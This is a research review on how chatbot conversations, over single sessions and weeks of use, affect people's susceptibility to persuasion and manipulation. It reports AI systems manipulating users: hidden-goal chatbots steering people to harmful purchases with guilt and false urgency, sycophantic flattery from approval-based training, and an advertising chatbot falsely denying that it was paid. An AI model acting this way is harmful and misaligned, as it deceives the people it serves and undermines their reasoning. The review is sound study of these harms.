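# How talking with language models affects people's susceptibility to manipulation

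## Persuasion, manipulation and what it means to be susceptible

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models, which are programs that have learned from a very large body of text to answer what people type. Hundreds of millions of people now talk with a chatbot each week, many of them with the same one for months, and these conversations can change what people believe and do. Researchers have measured that influence mostly in single conversations between a volunteer and an unfamiliar chatbot. Far fewer have studied whether using the same chatbot for a long time makes a person easier or harder to mislead.

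Persuasion means changing what someone believes or does through communication, whether fairly or unfairly. Manipulation is persuasion that works by bypassing or weakening a person's capacity to reason, for example by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting facts. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2026) contrasts manipulation with rational persuasion, which is open about its goal, offers relevant facts and sound reasons, and succeeds only if they hold up when the listener examines them.

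Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether to take a fixed-rate mortgage. The chatbot recommends the fixed rate, sets out what each option would cost if interest rates rose or fell by a point, and says which assumption, if changed, would reverse its advice. This is rational persuasion, and the user can check the sums and disagree. Now suppose the lender runs the chatbot, and it falsely claims that the offer closes tonight and adds that responsible parents do not gamble with the family home. False urgency and appeals to guilt are two of the eight manipulative cues that Akbulut and colleagues count in transcripts. The fixed rate may still be the right choice for this family, which is why they distinguish process harm, which occurs whenever someone tries to bypass a person's reasoning, from outcome harm, which occurs only if the attempt works and leaves the person worse off.

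Definitions of persuasion differ on whether it must be intentional. The survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (Noels, Rogiers and colleagues, 2024) counts only intentional attempts to move people in a specified direction. This rule works for choosing which experiments to include, but it excludes much ordinary chatbot use. *The AI's Poker Face* (2026) reports that people's opinions shifted in spoken conversations with a model, relative to a control group, even when nobody had instructed the model to persuade. A definition based on how the influence works, rather than on anyone's intent, can cover such cases without settling whether a language model has intentions.

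### Three abilities

Susceptibility is how much a person's beliefs or choices change in response to influence that they would reject on reflection. Someone who changes her mind after hearing a good argument is not susceptible in this sense. Resisting bad influence draws on at least three abilities: noticing the attempt, trusting the source the right amount, and correcting the belief afterwards. The second is usually called trust calibration, the match between how much a person relies on a source and how reliable that source is. A user who ignores a chatbot that is nearly always right is as badly calibrated as one who believes a chatbot that is often wrong.

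A person can have some of these abilities without the others. For example, a runner asks a chatbot about shoes and notices that it keeps steering her toward one brand. She buys that brand anyway because she assumes that a company might pay to be mentioned more often but not to be praised, so her trust is too high. Her brother doesn't notice the steering, but he never spends money on the word of a single source, so he looks up an independent test first. A friend is completely persuaded by the chatbot but readily drops the belief after reading the same test a week later.

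An experiment on book buying tested something close to the runner's case. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 regular e-book readers choose a title in one session, using either a search page or a chatbot. The researchers had randomly marked a fifth of the catalogue as sponsored. When they told the chatbot to push those books, 61.2% of participants chose one, compared with 22.4% of those who used search. Only 22.3% of the chatbot group reported any steering, so most failed to notice it. In another group, the researchers warned people beforehand and labelled the sponsored titles, but 55.5% still chose one, a drop too small to distinguish from chance.

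Correction also looked weak. Participants could keep their book or swap it for a dollar, and they made this choice again after the researchers told them which books were sponsored. In the groups whose chatbot had promoted sponsored titles, the share who kept the book fell by only about 5 percentage points. This small drop is hard to interpret because a sponsored book can also be good, and someone who keeps it after learning that it was sponsored may have reflected and decided that she wants it.

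The best recent evidence on trust calibration comes from experiments on political persuasion by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. They checked the factual claims each persuader made and asked listeners whether their partner had lied or made things up. Listeners' answers were nearly unrelated to the accuracy of the claims (a correlation of 0.05, where 1 would be a perfect match), which suggests that, at least within one conversation, people had almost no sense of how accurate their source was.

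### How studies measure influence

The most common measure is a belief rating. Participants rate their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, talk with the chatbot, and rate the statement again. Ratings also change for other reasons, such as people thinking the question over or reading it differently the second time. To account for this, researchers compare the change with that in a control group, which answers the same questions without the persuasive conversation.

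In a hypothetical experiment, 200 people's support for a rent cap averages 50 at the start. Half of them talk with a chatbot that argues for the cap, and their average rises to 62. The other half talk with it about cooking, and their average rises to 53. The persuasive effect is the difference between the two final averages, 9 points, rather than the first group's full 12-point rise.

A 9-point effect is an average shift on the scale, not the percentage of people who changed sides. Everyone might have moved a little, or a few people might have moved a long way. Hackenburg and colleagues report both figures. Among participants who initially opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking with an AI, far more than the average shift would suggest.

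The other main measure is the compliance rate, the share of people who do what the influence pushes them to do. In the bookshop experiment, 61.2% of people picked a sponsored title with the persuasive chatbot and 22.4% did with search, an effect of 38.8 percentage points. Akbulut and colleagues used both measures. They recorded beliefs on the 0–100 scale before and after a conversation of at least five exchanges, then asked participants to sign a petition or give up part of a cash bonus. Actions are harder to fake than ratings, but they depend on how much money is at stake. When Salvi and colleagues offered two dollars in a pilot, nearly everyone gave up the book.

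How to interpret a measured effect depends on what the control group did. Control participants in *DeliberationBench* (2026) chatted with the model about travel. Half of that study's topics concerned relations between people and chatbots, so chatting itself might have moved opinions. Akbulut and colleagues instead gave their control group information cards that favoured one side, so their figures measure what a conversation adds to one-sided reading. Stricter comparisons of this kind will tend to yield a smaller effect for the same chatbot.

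Neither measure distinguishes manipulation from other persuasion. A rating moves in the same way whether the chatbot gave a good reason or a false one, which is why Akbulut and colleagues call their outcome "persuasive efficacy". To measure susceptibility, an experimenter has to know that the advice was bad, or tell people afterwards how they were steered and see whether they change their minds.

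### How large the effect of one conversation is

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiments so far, in which 76,977 British adults talked politics for about nine minutes on average with models instructed to persuade them. The strongest commercial models shifted opinion by roughly 9 to 12 points relative to a control group, and between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. The 2026 experiments, led by the same researcher, compared newer models with human persuaders. Over a median of 14 minutes, the AI systems moved opinion by 13.9 points relative to a neutral chat, compared with 4.7 for untrained members of the public, 6.9 for professional canvassers, and 8.3 for debaters who had reached at least the semi-final of a major international competition. A single conversation also raised donations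 to Save the Children from a £1 bonus by 21 pence when an AI asked and by 7 pence when a canvasser did. Among participants who answered again five to ten months later, the AI effect on opinion had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and about four and a half months after the charity conversations there was no detectable effect on a new donation. The immediate effects are large by the standards of political persuasion, but they come from models instructed to persuade and from paid volunteers who stayed to the end.

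### Training on approval, and sycophancy

Commercial chatbots mostly do not have such orders, but they have been trained on what people like. A developer first trains the model to predict text, then to imitate sample answers. Next, the model writes several replies to a prompt, a scoring system rates them, and the developer adjusts the model to make high-scoring replies more likely. Part of the score usually comes from human approval. People compare pairs of replies, and a second program, the reward model, learns to predict which one they will prefer.

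Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) point out that agreeing with a user who is right is correct, and they count agreement as sycophantic only when the situation called for correction, qualification or resistance.

Training on approval can strengthen sycophancy, and *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) derives the effect mathematically. Training multiplies the chance of each reply by a weight that grows with the reply's score. Say a model would endorse a user's mistaken claim in 30 out of 100 replies and correct it in the other 70. If the endorsing replies carry twice the weight, the ratio becomes 60 to 70, and the model endorses the mistake about 46% of the time. This can happen even if nobody wants flattery,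 as long as raters on average like agreement slightly more than correction and the reward model learns this preference.

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users and encouraged their doubts and anger. It began withdrawing the update three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training score, which probably weakened the signal that had been limiting sycophancy.

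Researchers disagree about how much training on human approval is to blame for sycophancy. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three openly documented models after each stage of training. By the end of the imitation stage, the models already showed at least 92% of the sycophancy they had after training on preferences. Preference training increased sycophancy in only four of nine comparisons. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that human raters have only a modest preference for the more agreeable reply, often in cases where agreeing was right. These findings don't contradict the mathematical result, which assumes that agreement scores higher, but they do suggest that a model can become sycophantic earlier, from the text and sample answers it imitates.

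The usual experiments can miss sycophancy if they measure only movement towards a fixed position. A persuasive chatbot pulls people towards a position someone chose in advance, whereas a sycophantic one pushes them further in the direction they already leaned. Sycophancy may also increase as a chatbot learns more about the user. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed a matching profile of the user just before a question, inappropriate agreement rose by about 7 percentage points across 14 models. They tested single replies to scripted messages, with no real users, but many chatbots now carry such information from one conversation to the next.

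### What repeated use might do

There are three broad possibilities. People may learn the model's tricks, they may lower their guard, or little may change.

People can be expected to learn to resist persuasion as they gain persuasion knowledge, an understanding of how and why others try to persuade them. Friestad and Wright set out the theory in 1994 that people can resist an attempt at persuasion once they recognise it. Adults who have dealt with many salespeople, for example, know that "last one in stock" is meant to hurry them into buying. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) applies this theory to chatbots by warning people before they talk with one.

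*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) gives this some direct support. Its 1,500 British participants each had one conversation of two to six exchanges with a chatbot that argued for a policy. Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points with no notice, 13.1 with a label identifying the chatbot as an AI, and 6.3 with a notice that also disclosed the chatbot's aim and instructions. Participants who saw the fuller notice were also more aware afterwards that someone had tried to persuade them. Every group talked to the persuasive chatbot, so these figures are before-and-after changes and aren't exactly comparable to the 13.9 points above. The notice told participants about the chatbot's aim and instructions, but a regular user would have to work these out from experience, and the book buyers, most of whom saw no steering, had little experience to learn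 from.

If people do learn, a misleading argument should persuade them less in the tenth conversation than in the first, and they should get better at saying when someone is steering them. They should also keep accepting good advice. If good and bad advice become equally less persuasive, the person has become more distrustful in general, which reduces the measured effect of misleading arguments without making the person better at telling good advice from bad.

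If people become less wary of a chatbot over weeks of use, they should become easier to persuade with the same misleading argument and less likely to check what it tells them. The likely cause is how often the chatbot has been right in their earlier conversations. Someone who has received correct answers about recipes and spreadsheets may trust the chatbot about a pension, though those answers are little evidence that it is reliable on pensions. Hackenburg and colleagues note that messages can be unusually effective when they come from someone the reader already knows, and that their own persuaders were all strangers.

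Under the third possibility, the tenth conversation shifts opinions about as much as the first, but the total shift could still be large. Suppose each weekly conversation on one topic adds 10 points and half of the accumulated shift fades before the next. The user stands 10 points from the start after one conversation, 15 after two and 17.5 after three, and approaches 20, even though they are no more easily moved by any one conversation. An experimenter who measured opinions only at the end of the month could mistake this for increased susceptibility. To tell the two apart, the experimenter would need to measure opinions before and after each conversation and include a comparison group that has used the chatbot just as long without seeing the misleading argument.

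## Opinions, trust and attachment over weeks of conversation

Most experiments on how chatbots influence people end within one session. A few teams have followed the same people for two to four weeks. Over that time, people's stated convictions hardly changed, and average trust in one assistant stayed about the same. People became sadder to part from a warm chatbot but found it less engaging. Only one team tried to measure susceptibility to manipulation itself, and its study was small and had serious flaws.

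### Four weekly debates in Italy

In *Talk2AI* (Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues, 2026), 770 Italian adults each held four conversations with a language model, a week apart, in the spring of 2025. Each participant kept the same topic (climate change, health misinformation or anxiety about mathematics) and the same model throughout. The researchers picked the model at random from GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and a Mistral model. Each side sent ten messages per conversation, and the participant's first message had to state their view in at least 50 words.

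These conversations were closer to debating practice than to ordinary chatbot use. Cards on the screen suggested ways to challenge the model, such as asking whether it was sure. The model had hidden instructions to point out fallacies in the participant's first message and never to let the participant change the subject, but neither instruction was to argue for a particular side. A participant may therefore have changed her mind because the model found a real mistake in her reasoning, which would not make her susceptible to manipulation.

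After each conversation, participants rated how strong their initial arguments still seemed and how much the conversation had changed their opinion, both on a scale up to 100. They also rated how human the model seemed and divided an imaginary 100 euros between themselves and a charity.

Carrillo, Citraro and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues*, analysed these ratings and found what they call inertia in convictions. They sorted the ratings into five bands, from "10 or less" to "90 or more", and counted how often people moved between bands from week to week. They compared these counts with those expected if each person's later ratings had come in random order. People stayed in the same band more often than random ordering would produce, and when they did move, they mostly moved to a neighbouring band. Across all the ratings,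 the typical weekly change was about 10 points.

A participant might rate the strength of her arguments about climate policy at 92 after the first conversation, then at 85, 90 and 88. Her ratings cross the line between the top two bands three times but stay within seven points of each other. Carrillo and colleagues call this pattern inertia. People who started out highly convinced rarely ended up in the lower bands.

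Inertia doesn't show that the chatbots had no effect. Most people's views on climate change would probably change little in a month without a chatbot, and Carrillo and colleagues describe no comparison group without one. Participants also gave their first rating only after the first conversation, so if that conversation moved our participant from 99 to 92, the data don't include that drop.

When asked about opinion change, however, many participants gave ratings between 60 and 90, so they felt that the conversation had changed their view quite a lot, although their conviction in their original arguments stayed high. Carrillo and colleagues interpret this rating as a sense of having been influenced rather than as a measure of changed belief. That seems right to me, but participants may also have learned a good deal about the topic without changing sides, or been polite about a conversation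 that a researcher had arranged.

Trust in language models predicted reported opinion change better than anything else the researchers measured. People who were more agreeable, more extraverted or fonder of effortful thinking also reported more change. People who enjoy thinking may have engaged more with the arguments, so this last result fits poorly with the idea that persuaded users are gullible. Together, the predictors accounted for about a third of the variation between ratings. The analysis found differences of degree and gives no reason to think that less susceptible people are immune, although the paper's title claims that models can persuade "only" susceptible people.

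The full title also says that persuasion works "via trust in AI", which is a claim about cause. Trusting people may well examine a chatbot's arguments less closely and so accept more of them. But persuasion could also increase trust. From the second week onwards, participants rated their trust after they had already talked with the same model, and a conversation that changed someone's mind for good reasons could have raised that rating. Some people may also give high numbers on every scale, which would link the two ratings even if neither affected the other. The trust scores of 69 of the 770 participants are hard to interpret, because these people said at registration that they had never heard of language models like ChatGPT.

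Researchers could separate these explanations by randomly assigning participants to conversations that raise or lower their trust. For a week, half could talk with a chatbot that is noticeably right and half with one that makes visible mistakes. The chatbot would then present the same argument to everyone. Carrillo and colleagues randomised which model participants used, but did not randomise how much participants trusted it.

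Dropout also limits the findings. Of 2,644 people who registered, 814 finished all four conversations, and the researchers kept 770 after checking the data. People who disliked being contradicted by a machine could leave, so those who remained may be unusually patient with chatbots or unusually secure in their opinions.

### Whether trust grows and influence follows

Ischen, Araujo and colleagues (2024), in *Persuasion at First Sight?*, tested whether people come to trust an assistant through repeated use and are then easier to persuade. For 15 weekdays, 242 people in the Netherlands received recipes from a virtual assistant. On days 5, 10 and 15, the assistant also recommended a lemonade from a little-known brand. On those days, participants rated their trust in the assistant, their opinion of the brand and their likelihood of buying the lemonade on scales from 1 to 7.

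The assistant followed a predefined dialogue and was not a modern language model. It greeted the participant, asked what kind of food they wanted and fetched a matching recipe from an online service. It could not argue for the lemonade or answer an objection to it.

Average trust did not grow (4.76 on day 5, 4.74 on day 10 and 4.81 on day 15). Opinion of the brand still rose from 4.55 to 4.91, so an increase in average trust can't explain the rise. People may have liked the brand more because they had heard of it more often. Ischen and colleagues also asked about two brands that the assistant never mentioned, which could have helped to check this, but they analysed only the recommended brand. They collected the first ratings after the first recommendation, so the effect of that recommendation is missing here too.

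Ischen and colleagues did find one link between trust and later influence. They compared each person with their own average, which matters because a generally trusting person may also like most brands. People who reported more trust than usual on day 10 (5.5 instead of 5, for example) on average liked the lemonade brand more than usual on day 15. The same link did not appear between days 5 and 10, and trust did not predict later intention to buy in either period. One positive result out of four, in a statistical model that fitted the data only moderately well, is weak evidence that trust makes people easier to persuade.

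The experiment also could not show whether frequent use builds trust, because participants varied too little in how often they used the assistant. Nearly everyone used it almost every day, and participants completed an average of 4.7 of 5 possible conversations between one questionnaire and the next.

Araujo and Bol (2023), in *From speaking like a person to being personal*, studied 179 people who had repeated conversations with an agent that could personalise what it said. They measured trust, the perceived credibility of the information, how much people disclosed and whether they followed the agent's recommendations. They report in their summary that personalisation and repeated exposure acted together on these outcomes, but not whether trust or advice-following rose or fell. The agent may not have been a large language model, since the summary describes it only as able to personalise a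 conversation. The experiment is a reason to study personalisation over time, but it isn't evidence that growing trust led to growing influence.

### When the model moves towards the user

Influence can also run from the user to the chatbot. In *Beyond One-Way Influence*, Jiang, Caliskan and colleagues (2025) recruited 266 American adults for a single session of at least ten minutes, so their results cover a few exchanges, not weeks of use. Each participant considered a question such as whether parents should use GPS trackers for their children. One group debated it with GPT-4o, instructed to take the opposite side. Another debated a version that also had information about their background and opinions. The control group read a statement against their view and could search the web.

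Participants rated their agreement before and after the conversation. The researchers measured the chatbot's final agreement by giving it the transcript and asking for a rating. The table shows the average size of the change on a five-point scale.

| Group | Change in participants | Change in the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Read a statement | 0.75 | none |
| Standard chatbot | 0.87 | 1.19 |
| Personalised chatbot | 0.93 | 1.48 |

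Jiang and colleagues conclude that people's opinions barely shifted while the model's shifted substantially. Their conclusion about the model is well supported. The gap between the participant's opinion and the standard chatbot's fell by about half, from 3.5 points to 1.7, mostly because the chatbot's opinion moved toward the participant's. The chatbot usually ended near the middle rather than on the participant's side.

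The conclusion about people needs more care. Participants in every group changed their ratings by roughly three-quarters of a point or more, but debating a chatbot instead of reading a statement added little to that change. For the standard chatbot, the difference was 0.12 points, with a margin of error from about −0.2 to 0.5. On a five-point scale, 0.4 points is equivalent to 10 points out of 100, so the experiment was too small to rule out an added effect of the size found in the large political experiments. The averages also ignore direction, so someone who went from 4 to 3 and someone who went from 4 to 5 both count as having changed by one point, although only one of them moved towards the chatbot.

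Participants noticed that the chatbot's views had moved closer to theirs, but they thought the shift was smaller than the researchers measured. This could lead people to misjudge how much to trust a chatbot. A user who sees it go from disagreeing to half agreeing may conclude that her case is strong, when it would also have moved toward someone arguing the opposite. One session can't show whether this drift builds up over weeks, for instance in a chatbot that remembers earlier conversations, or whether it contributes to the delusions some people have developed after heavy use.

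### Attachment over a month

Attachment to a chatbot could plausibly make a person less willing to question it, though someone may be attached without believing what it says. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week trial in which 2,028 British adults talked with a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday. The researchers randomised how strongly the chatbot sought a relationship with the user.

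Kirk and colleagues used a steering vector to make five versions of Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from Meta, ranging from cold and formal to very friendly. A language model represents text internally as lists of numbers, and researchers can find a pattern in those numbers, the steering vector, that goes with a trait such as warmth. Adding the pattern while the model writes makes its replies warmer, and subtracting it makes them colder. The warm versions joked, claimed to have feelings and experiences, and gradually disclosed more about themselves. The researchers estimated that the typical model released in 2025 was slightly warmer than unmodified Llama.

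At first, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session the gap had shrunk to 4 points, because the warm versions had become less appealing and people had got used to the cold ones. Participants never rated the warm versions as more helpful. Moderately warm versions were the most popular, and the warmest put some people off.

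People with a warm version of the chatbot showed more attachment to it. Averaged over the month, they scored 6 points higher on sadness when conversations ended, 10 points higher on feeling understood, and 2.7 points higher on reliance, which included acting on the chatbot's advice. Over the weeks, sadness at parting rose in all groups, and faster with the warm versions, while the feeling of being understood declined. Most of the rise in sadness came in the final week, when participants were about to lose daily access. Kirk and colleagues describe the combination as wanting the chatbot more while liking it less. They found no discernible benefit to psychological or social health after four weeks.

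The researchers also assigned conversation topics at random, and talking about emotional and personal matters had a larger effect on reliance. In the first week, people who discussed these topics scored 7 points higher than people who discussed British politics. In the fourth week, they scored 10 points higher. This is the clearest randomised evidence among these studies that reliance can grow with repeated use, at least relative to another kind of conversation.

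The researchers assigned each person a version of the chatbot and a topic, so the differences between those groups are effects of the chatbot or the conversation. Other results from the trial don't show cause and effect in this way. Before the trial, heavy users of AI were 11 times more likely than others to have sought companionship or emotional support from it, but loneliness or curiosity could lead people both to use AI heavily and to seek that support. The general rise in sadness is also hard to attribute to the chatbot, since everyone was approaching the end of the trial at the same time.

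The same distinction matters in a four-week trial that OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran with 981 people. The researchers randomly assigned participants to text or voice and to different kinds of conversation, and measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use. Participants chose how much time to spend beyond a daily minimum, and those who spent more tended to be lonelier and more dependent. Heavy use may make people lonely, but lonely people may also talk with a chatbot for longer. Random assignment to text or voice can't separate these explanations, because the researchers didn't assign how long people talked.

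Neither trial measured susceptibility to manipulation. Kirk and colleagues measured liking, attachment, wellbeing and beliefs about AI, while the OpenAI and MIT trial measured loneliness and dependence. Reliance is the closest measure, but acting on a chatbot's advice is a mistake only if the advice is bad. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, people relied somewhat more on the warm versions without finding them more helpful, which hints at poor calibration. A test of susceptibility would have to include some wrong advice and check whether more attached people followed it more often.

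### A claim that repeated manipulation slows recovery

Asif, Rosales Laguan and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Manipulate*, exposed people to manipulative replies. Their 120 participants each completed twelve tasks in a session of about 40 minutes. Some replies were neutral, and others appealed to authority, urgency, popular opinion or the common good. The researchers checked for lasting effects after a day and after a week. They report that three or more manipulative interactions reduced the rate of recovery by an average of 28%. For example, if half of an induced change would normally fade in a day, a 28% lower rate would mean only 36% faded.

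That would be an important result, since it concerns people's ability to correct a belief after being misled. But Asif and colleagues give no margin of error for the 28% and no table of the data behind it. They also don't explain whom they compared. Everyone completed twelve tasks, and if the researchers spread the four kinds of manipulation and the neutral replies at all evenly, each person encountered manipulation in at least three of them.

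The recovery rate itself comes from a mathematical model that Asif and colleagues adapted from epidemiology, in which people pass from susceptible to influenced to recovered. They write the change in the influenced group as

dI/dt = βSI − (α + ν)I

where S and I are the susceptible and influenced groups, β is the rate at which manipulation spreads, α is recovery through awareness and ν is the effect of repeated exposure. With a positive ν, repeated exposure makes the influenced group shrink faster, which is the opposite of what they claim to have found. The results for neutral replies are puzzling as well. Asif and colleagues report a recovery rate of 0.68 and some persistence after a week for these replies, although there was no manipulation to recover from.

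Some of the statistics are inconsistent. Asif and colleagues give the correlation between the intensity of the manipulation and participants' vulnerability to it as 0.71 in one place and 0.90 in another. They may have calculated the lower figure from individual responses and the higher one from group averages, which usually correlate more strongly, but they don't say so. They also give the effect size for framing as 0.41 (partial eta squared, which compares variation due to the framing with unexplained variation), but the test result beside it implies about 0.19.

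Their measure of vulnerability is hard to interpret too. It combines compliance, emotional reaction and "trust calibration", which they define as a change in how much people say they trust AI. Someone who trusted the chatbot less after a manipulative reply might have become better calibrated, but this measure couldn't detect that. The 28% figure is still a hypothesis that needs independent testing, and it concerns one session with follow-ups rather than weeks of use.

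### Months of use and a new manipulator

None of these teams measured whether months of ordinary chatbot use change how well people resist a new manipulator. The longest trials lasted four weeks, and none ended by testing people with an unfamiliar chatbot that gave misleading advice. A person could come to accept almost anything from the assistant she uses every day and still be as wary as ever of unfamiliar ones, or long experience with a good assistant could make her less careful with all of them.

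Alongside the daily users, Kirk and colleagues ran a second trial in which 1,506 people had only one conversation and returned a month later. They could have run a first test of whether regular use changes people's resistance to manipulation by adding a final session in which a new chatbot gave everyone in both trials the same mixture of sound and misleading advice. For a longer test, researchers could give a free subscription to a random half of a group of light users and compare the two halves after six months, since they could hardly forbid people to use chatbots for that long.

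## Noticing manipulation and resisting it

Months of using chatbots can help a person resist a manipulative one only if she notices what it is doing and noticing changes what she believes or chooses. Researchers have studied both steps, but so far only in single sessions. Many participants didn't notice the influence. In one experiment about half did, and they seemed to be influenced as much as those who didn't.

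### Advertisements inside the answer

Tang, Sun and colleagues built a chatbot that placed advertisements inside its answers (*GenAI Advertising*, 2024; journal version, *Ads that Talk Back*, 2025). For each request, the system identified the topic, randomly picked one of ten suitable products, and instructed the model to work it into the reply where relevant. The system also guessed the user's age, interests and personality from the conversation and used these guesses to tailor the advertising.

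The 179 participants, all in the United States, thought they were assessing the chatbot's personality. For about half an hour they gave it tasks such as planning meals or drafting a cover letter. About a third saw no advertisements, another third saw unlabeled advertisements, and the rest saw advertisements with a small "Sponsored" link in the corner of the reply. Products came up about eight times per conversation on average.

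Among participants shown the advertising label, 49% did not notice it, and only four clicked on it. Between 67% and 88% of participants in the groups with advertisements noticed products or brands in the replies, but many took them for ordinary suggestions. One saw Coursera and LinkedIn mentioned and assumed that the chatbot had picked them because they were popular and trustworthy. Others took the advertisers' links for references. Users need to know that a product is there as an advertisement before they can discount the recommendation, and these participants did not realize it.

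When the chatbot ran on GPT-4o, the more capable of the two models in the experiment, participants rated the version with unlabelled advertisements as more credible and more helpful than the version without advertisements. Each combination of model and advertising had only about 30 participants, so this difference could easily be smaller or absent in a larger sample.

Around 18 participants questioned the chatbot about the advertising, far more than clicked on the label. One complained that the chatbot had answered no when asked whether it was advertising for money. Asking the chatbot is a natural way to check, but it only works if the chatbot answers honestly.

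Tang and colleagues did not test whether the advertisements changed what people bought. In the bookshop experiment by Salvi and colleagues, steering affected purchases, and most participants did not notice it.

### Chatbots with a hidden goal

For *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) wrote scenarios in which the chatbot's preferred option was bad for the user, unlike an advertiser's product, which may still suit the customer. Each of the 233 participants worked through three scenarios in one sitting. Some had to choose a fitness tracker, a weight-loss medicine and an online clothes shop. Others had to decide how to deal with low self-esteem, a conflict with a friend and criticism at work.

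Every scenario had one good option and three harmful ones. The harmful purchases included a suspiciously cheap product that could only be pre-ordered, one that cost more than the stated budget, and one whose subscription fees would eventually exceed that budget. The harmful ways of coping were withdrawing, venting without trying to solve the problem, and blaming oneself. Participants rated all four options, talked with GPT-4o for at least ten turns, and rated the options again.

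In the first manipulative version, the model had hidden instructions to steer the participant toward one harmful option. Under these instructions, the model would earn 100 points if the participant chose that option, 50 for another harmful option and none for the good one. A second manipulative version had the same goal and a list of psychological tactics, such as charm, guilt and false urgency. The control group talked with a neutral version instructed to give unbiased help and serve the user's interests. All three versions had the participant's personality scores.

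The table shows how often participants switched to a harmful option and what share of them mentioned a possible hidden motive in their feedback afterwards.

| Chatbot | Switched to a harmful purchase | Switched to a harmful way of coping | Mentioned a motive (purchases) | Mentioned a motive (coping) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 28.3% | 12.8% | 0% | 2.5% |
| Hidden goal | 61.4% | 42.3% | 13.2% | 8.1% |
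| Hidden goal and tactics | 59.6% | 41.5% | 28.9% | 9.7% |

The hidden goal on its own raised the rate of harmful switches by about 33 percentage points for purchases and 30 for coping. The paper's abstract gives different purchase figures, 62.3% with the hidden goal and 35.8% with the neutral chatbot, which would put the purchase effect at about 27 points. That effect is large either way, but participants were playing an imaginary user with an imaginary budget and might have thought harder about their own money.

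Sabour and colleagues did not ask participants whether they suspected anything, so the last two columns count only people who mentioned suspicions unprompted. The true share of suspicious people may be higher. The researchers also take high helpfulness ratings (87% of purchasers found the chatbot with the hidden goal helpful) as a sign that people were unaware. That inference is shaky, since a customer can find a salesman helpful while knowing that he earns a commission.

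Adding tactics more than doubled the share of purchasers who mentioned a motive, yet harmful purchases stayed at about 60%. Suspicion may have given no protection, or the tactics may have persuaded some people more strongly while making others more wary, so that the two effects cancelled out. The groups had roughly 40 people each, so the rise in suspicion amounts to about six people, too few to tell which explanation is right.

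*The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026) used a much larger sample and more ordinary conversations. Its 1,035 participants, from the United States and Britain, each chose an everyday question, such as whether to start investing or whether companies can be trusted with personal data, and discussed it with GPT-4o for five to ten exchanges. In two of the six groups, the model had a hidden goal that served its operator, such as making the user dependent on the chatbot or encouraging spending. In two others, its hidden goal was meant to benefit the user, and in the two control groups it had no hidden goal. In one group of each pair, the model had information about the participant's background and personality.

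Participants rated a related belief from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, such as whether investing more money is generally a good idea even when the risk is high. Ratings changed by about 16 points on average, counting rises and falls alike and combining all six groups, including the two with no hidden goal. This average therefore doesn't measure the effect of the hidden goals, and it can't be compared with the differences from a control group that Hackenburg and colleagues report. The median change, with increases counted as positive and decreases as negative, was close to zero.

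The experiment by Shen and colleagues suggests that detecting manipulative language is a poor way to tell how far someone's beliefs have moved. They had GPT-4o assess every transcript using instructions from earlier work on detecting manipulation. Its judgments of whether a conversation contained lies or manipulative tactics had almost no correlation with the size of the belief change (between −0.05 and 0.04). A general rating of how persuasive the conversation was had a slightly higher correlation, at 0.14. Displays that flag tactics as people chat could therefore flag conversations that leave the user unmoved and miss ones that change her mind.

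That correlation must be weak partly because of noise, since people rarely give exactly the same rating twice. Language models did better when Shen and colleagues asked them to predict each person's final rating, with correlations of 0.38 to 0.46 between the predicted and actual change. However, the models also saw the first rating, which helps predict the change even without the conversation, because someone who starts at 95 has much more room to fall than to rise.

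### A friendly manner and an unused button

A chatbot's manner can also make people less wary, even when the chatbot has no hidden goal. In *Chat but Verify*, Liao and Sundar studied 477 people who believed they were trying a new health assistant. Each participant sent one prompt from a prepared list and received false information. One false claim was that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy (McVerry, 2026, *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*).

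In one experiment, researchers randomised how conversational an assistant was. According to Digital Trends, the warm version made small talk, remembered details and displayed its words gradually, as if someone were typing. The other version gave an impersonal reply all at once. People who used the warm version found false information more credible.

Liao and Sundar explain this with what they call the negative machine heuristic, a rule of thumb that machines are mechanical, cannot make subjective judgements and cannot detect emotions. Applying this rule gives people a reason to doubt an assistant's medical advice, but they are less likely to think of the rule, and so to doubt the advice, when the reply sounds like a considerate human. This explanation is less certain than the effect itself, because the researchers randomised the assistant's style but not how mechanical people thought it was.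 Participants who liked the warm version might have trusted it more and also thought it less mechanical, without one causing the other.

The experiment also varied what participants could do about their doubts. One group saw a small icon warning that the information might be wrong. A second could not continue without clicking a button that checked the claim against evidence, and a third could choose whether to click it. The fourth had no such option. McVerry reports that trust fell only among people who clicked.

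The icon probably had so little effect because its warning applied to any chatbot answer and gave people no information about ginger and cancer in particular. The button did give them that information, but only if they pressed it, and only about half did when pressing was optional. If checking lowers a claim's credibility by two points on some scale and half of users check, an optional button lowers the average by one point, and the users who don't check believe the claim as much as before.

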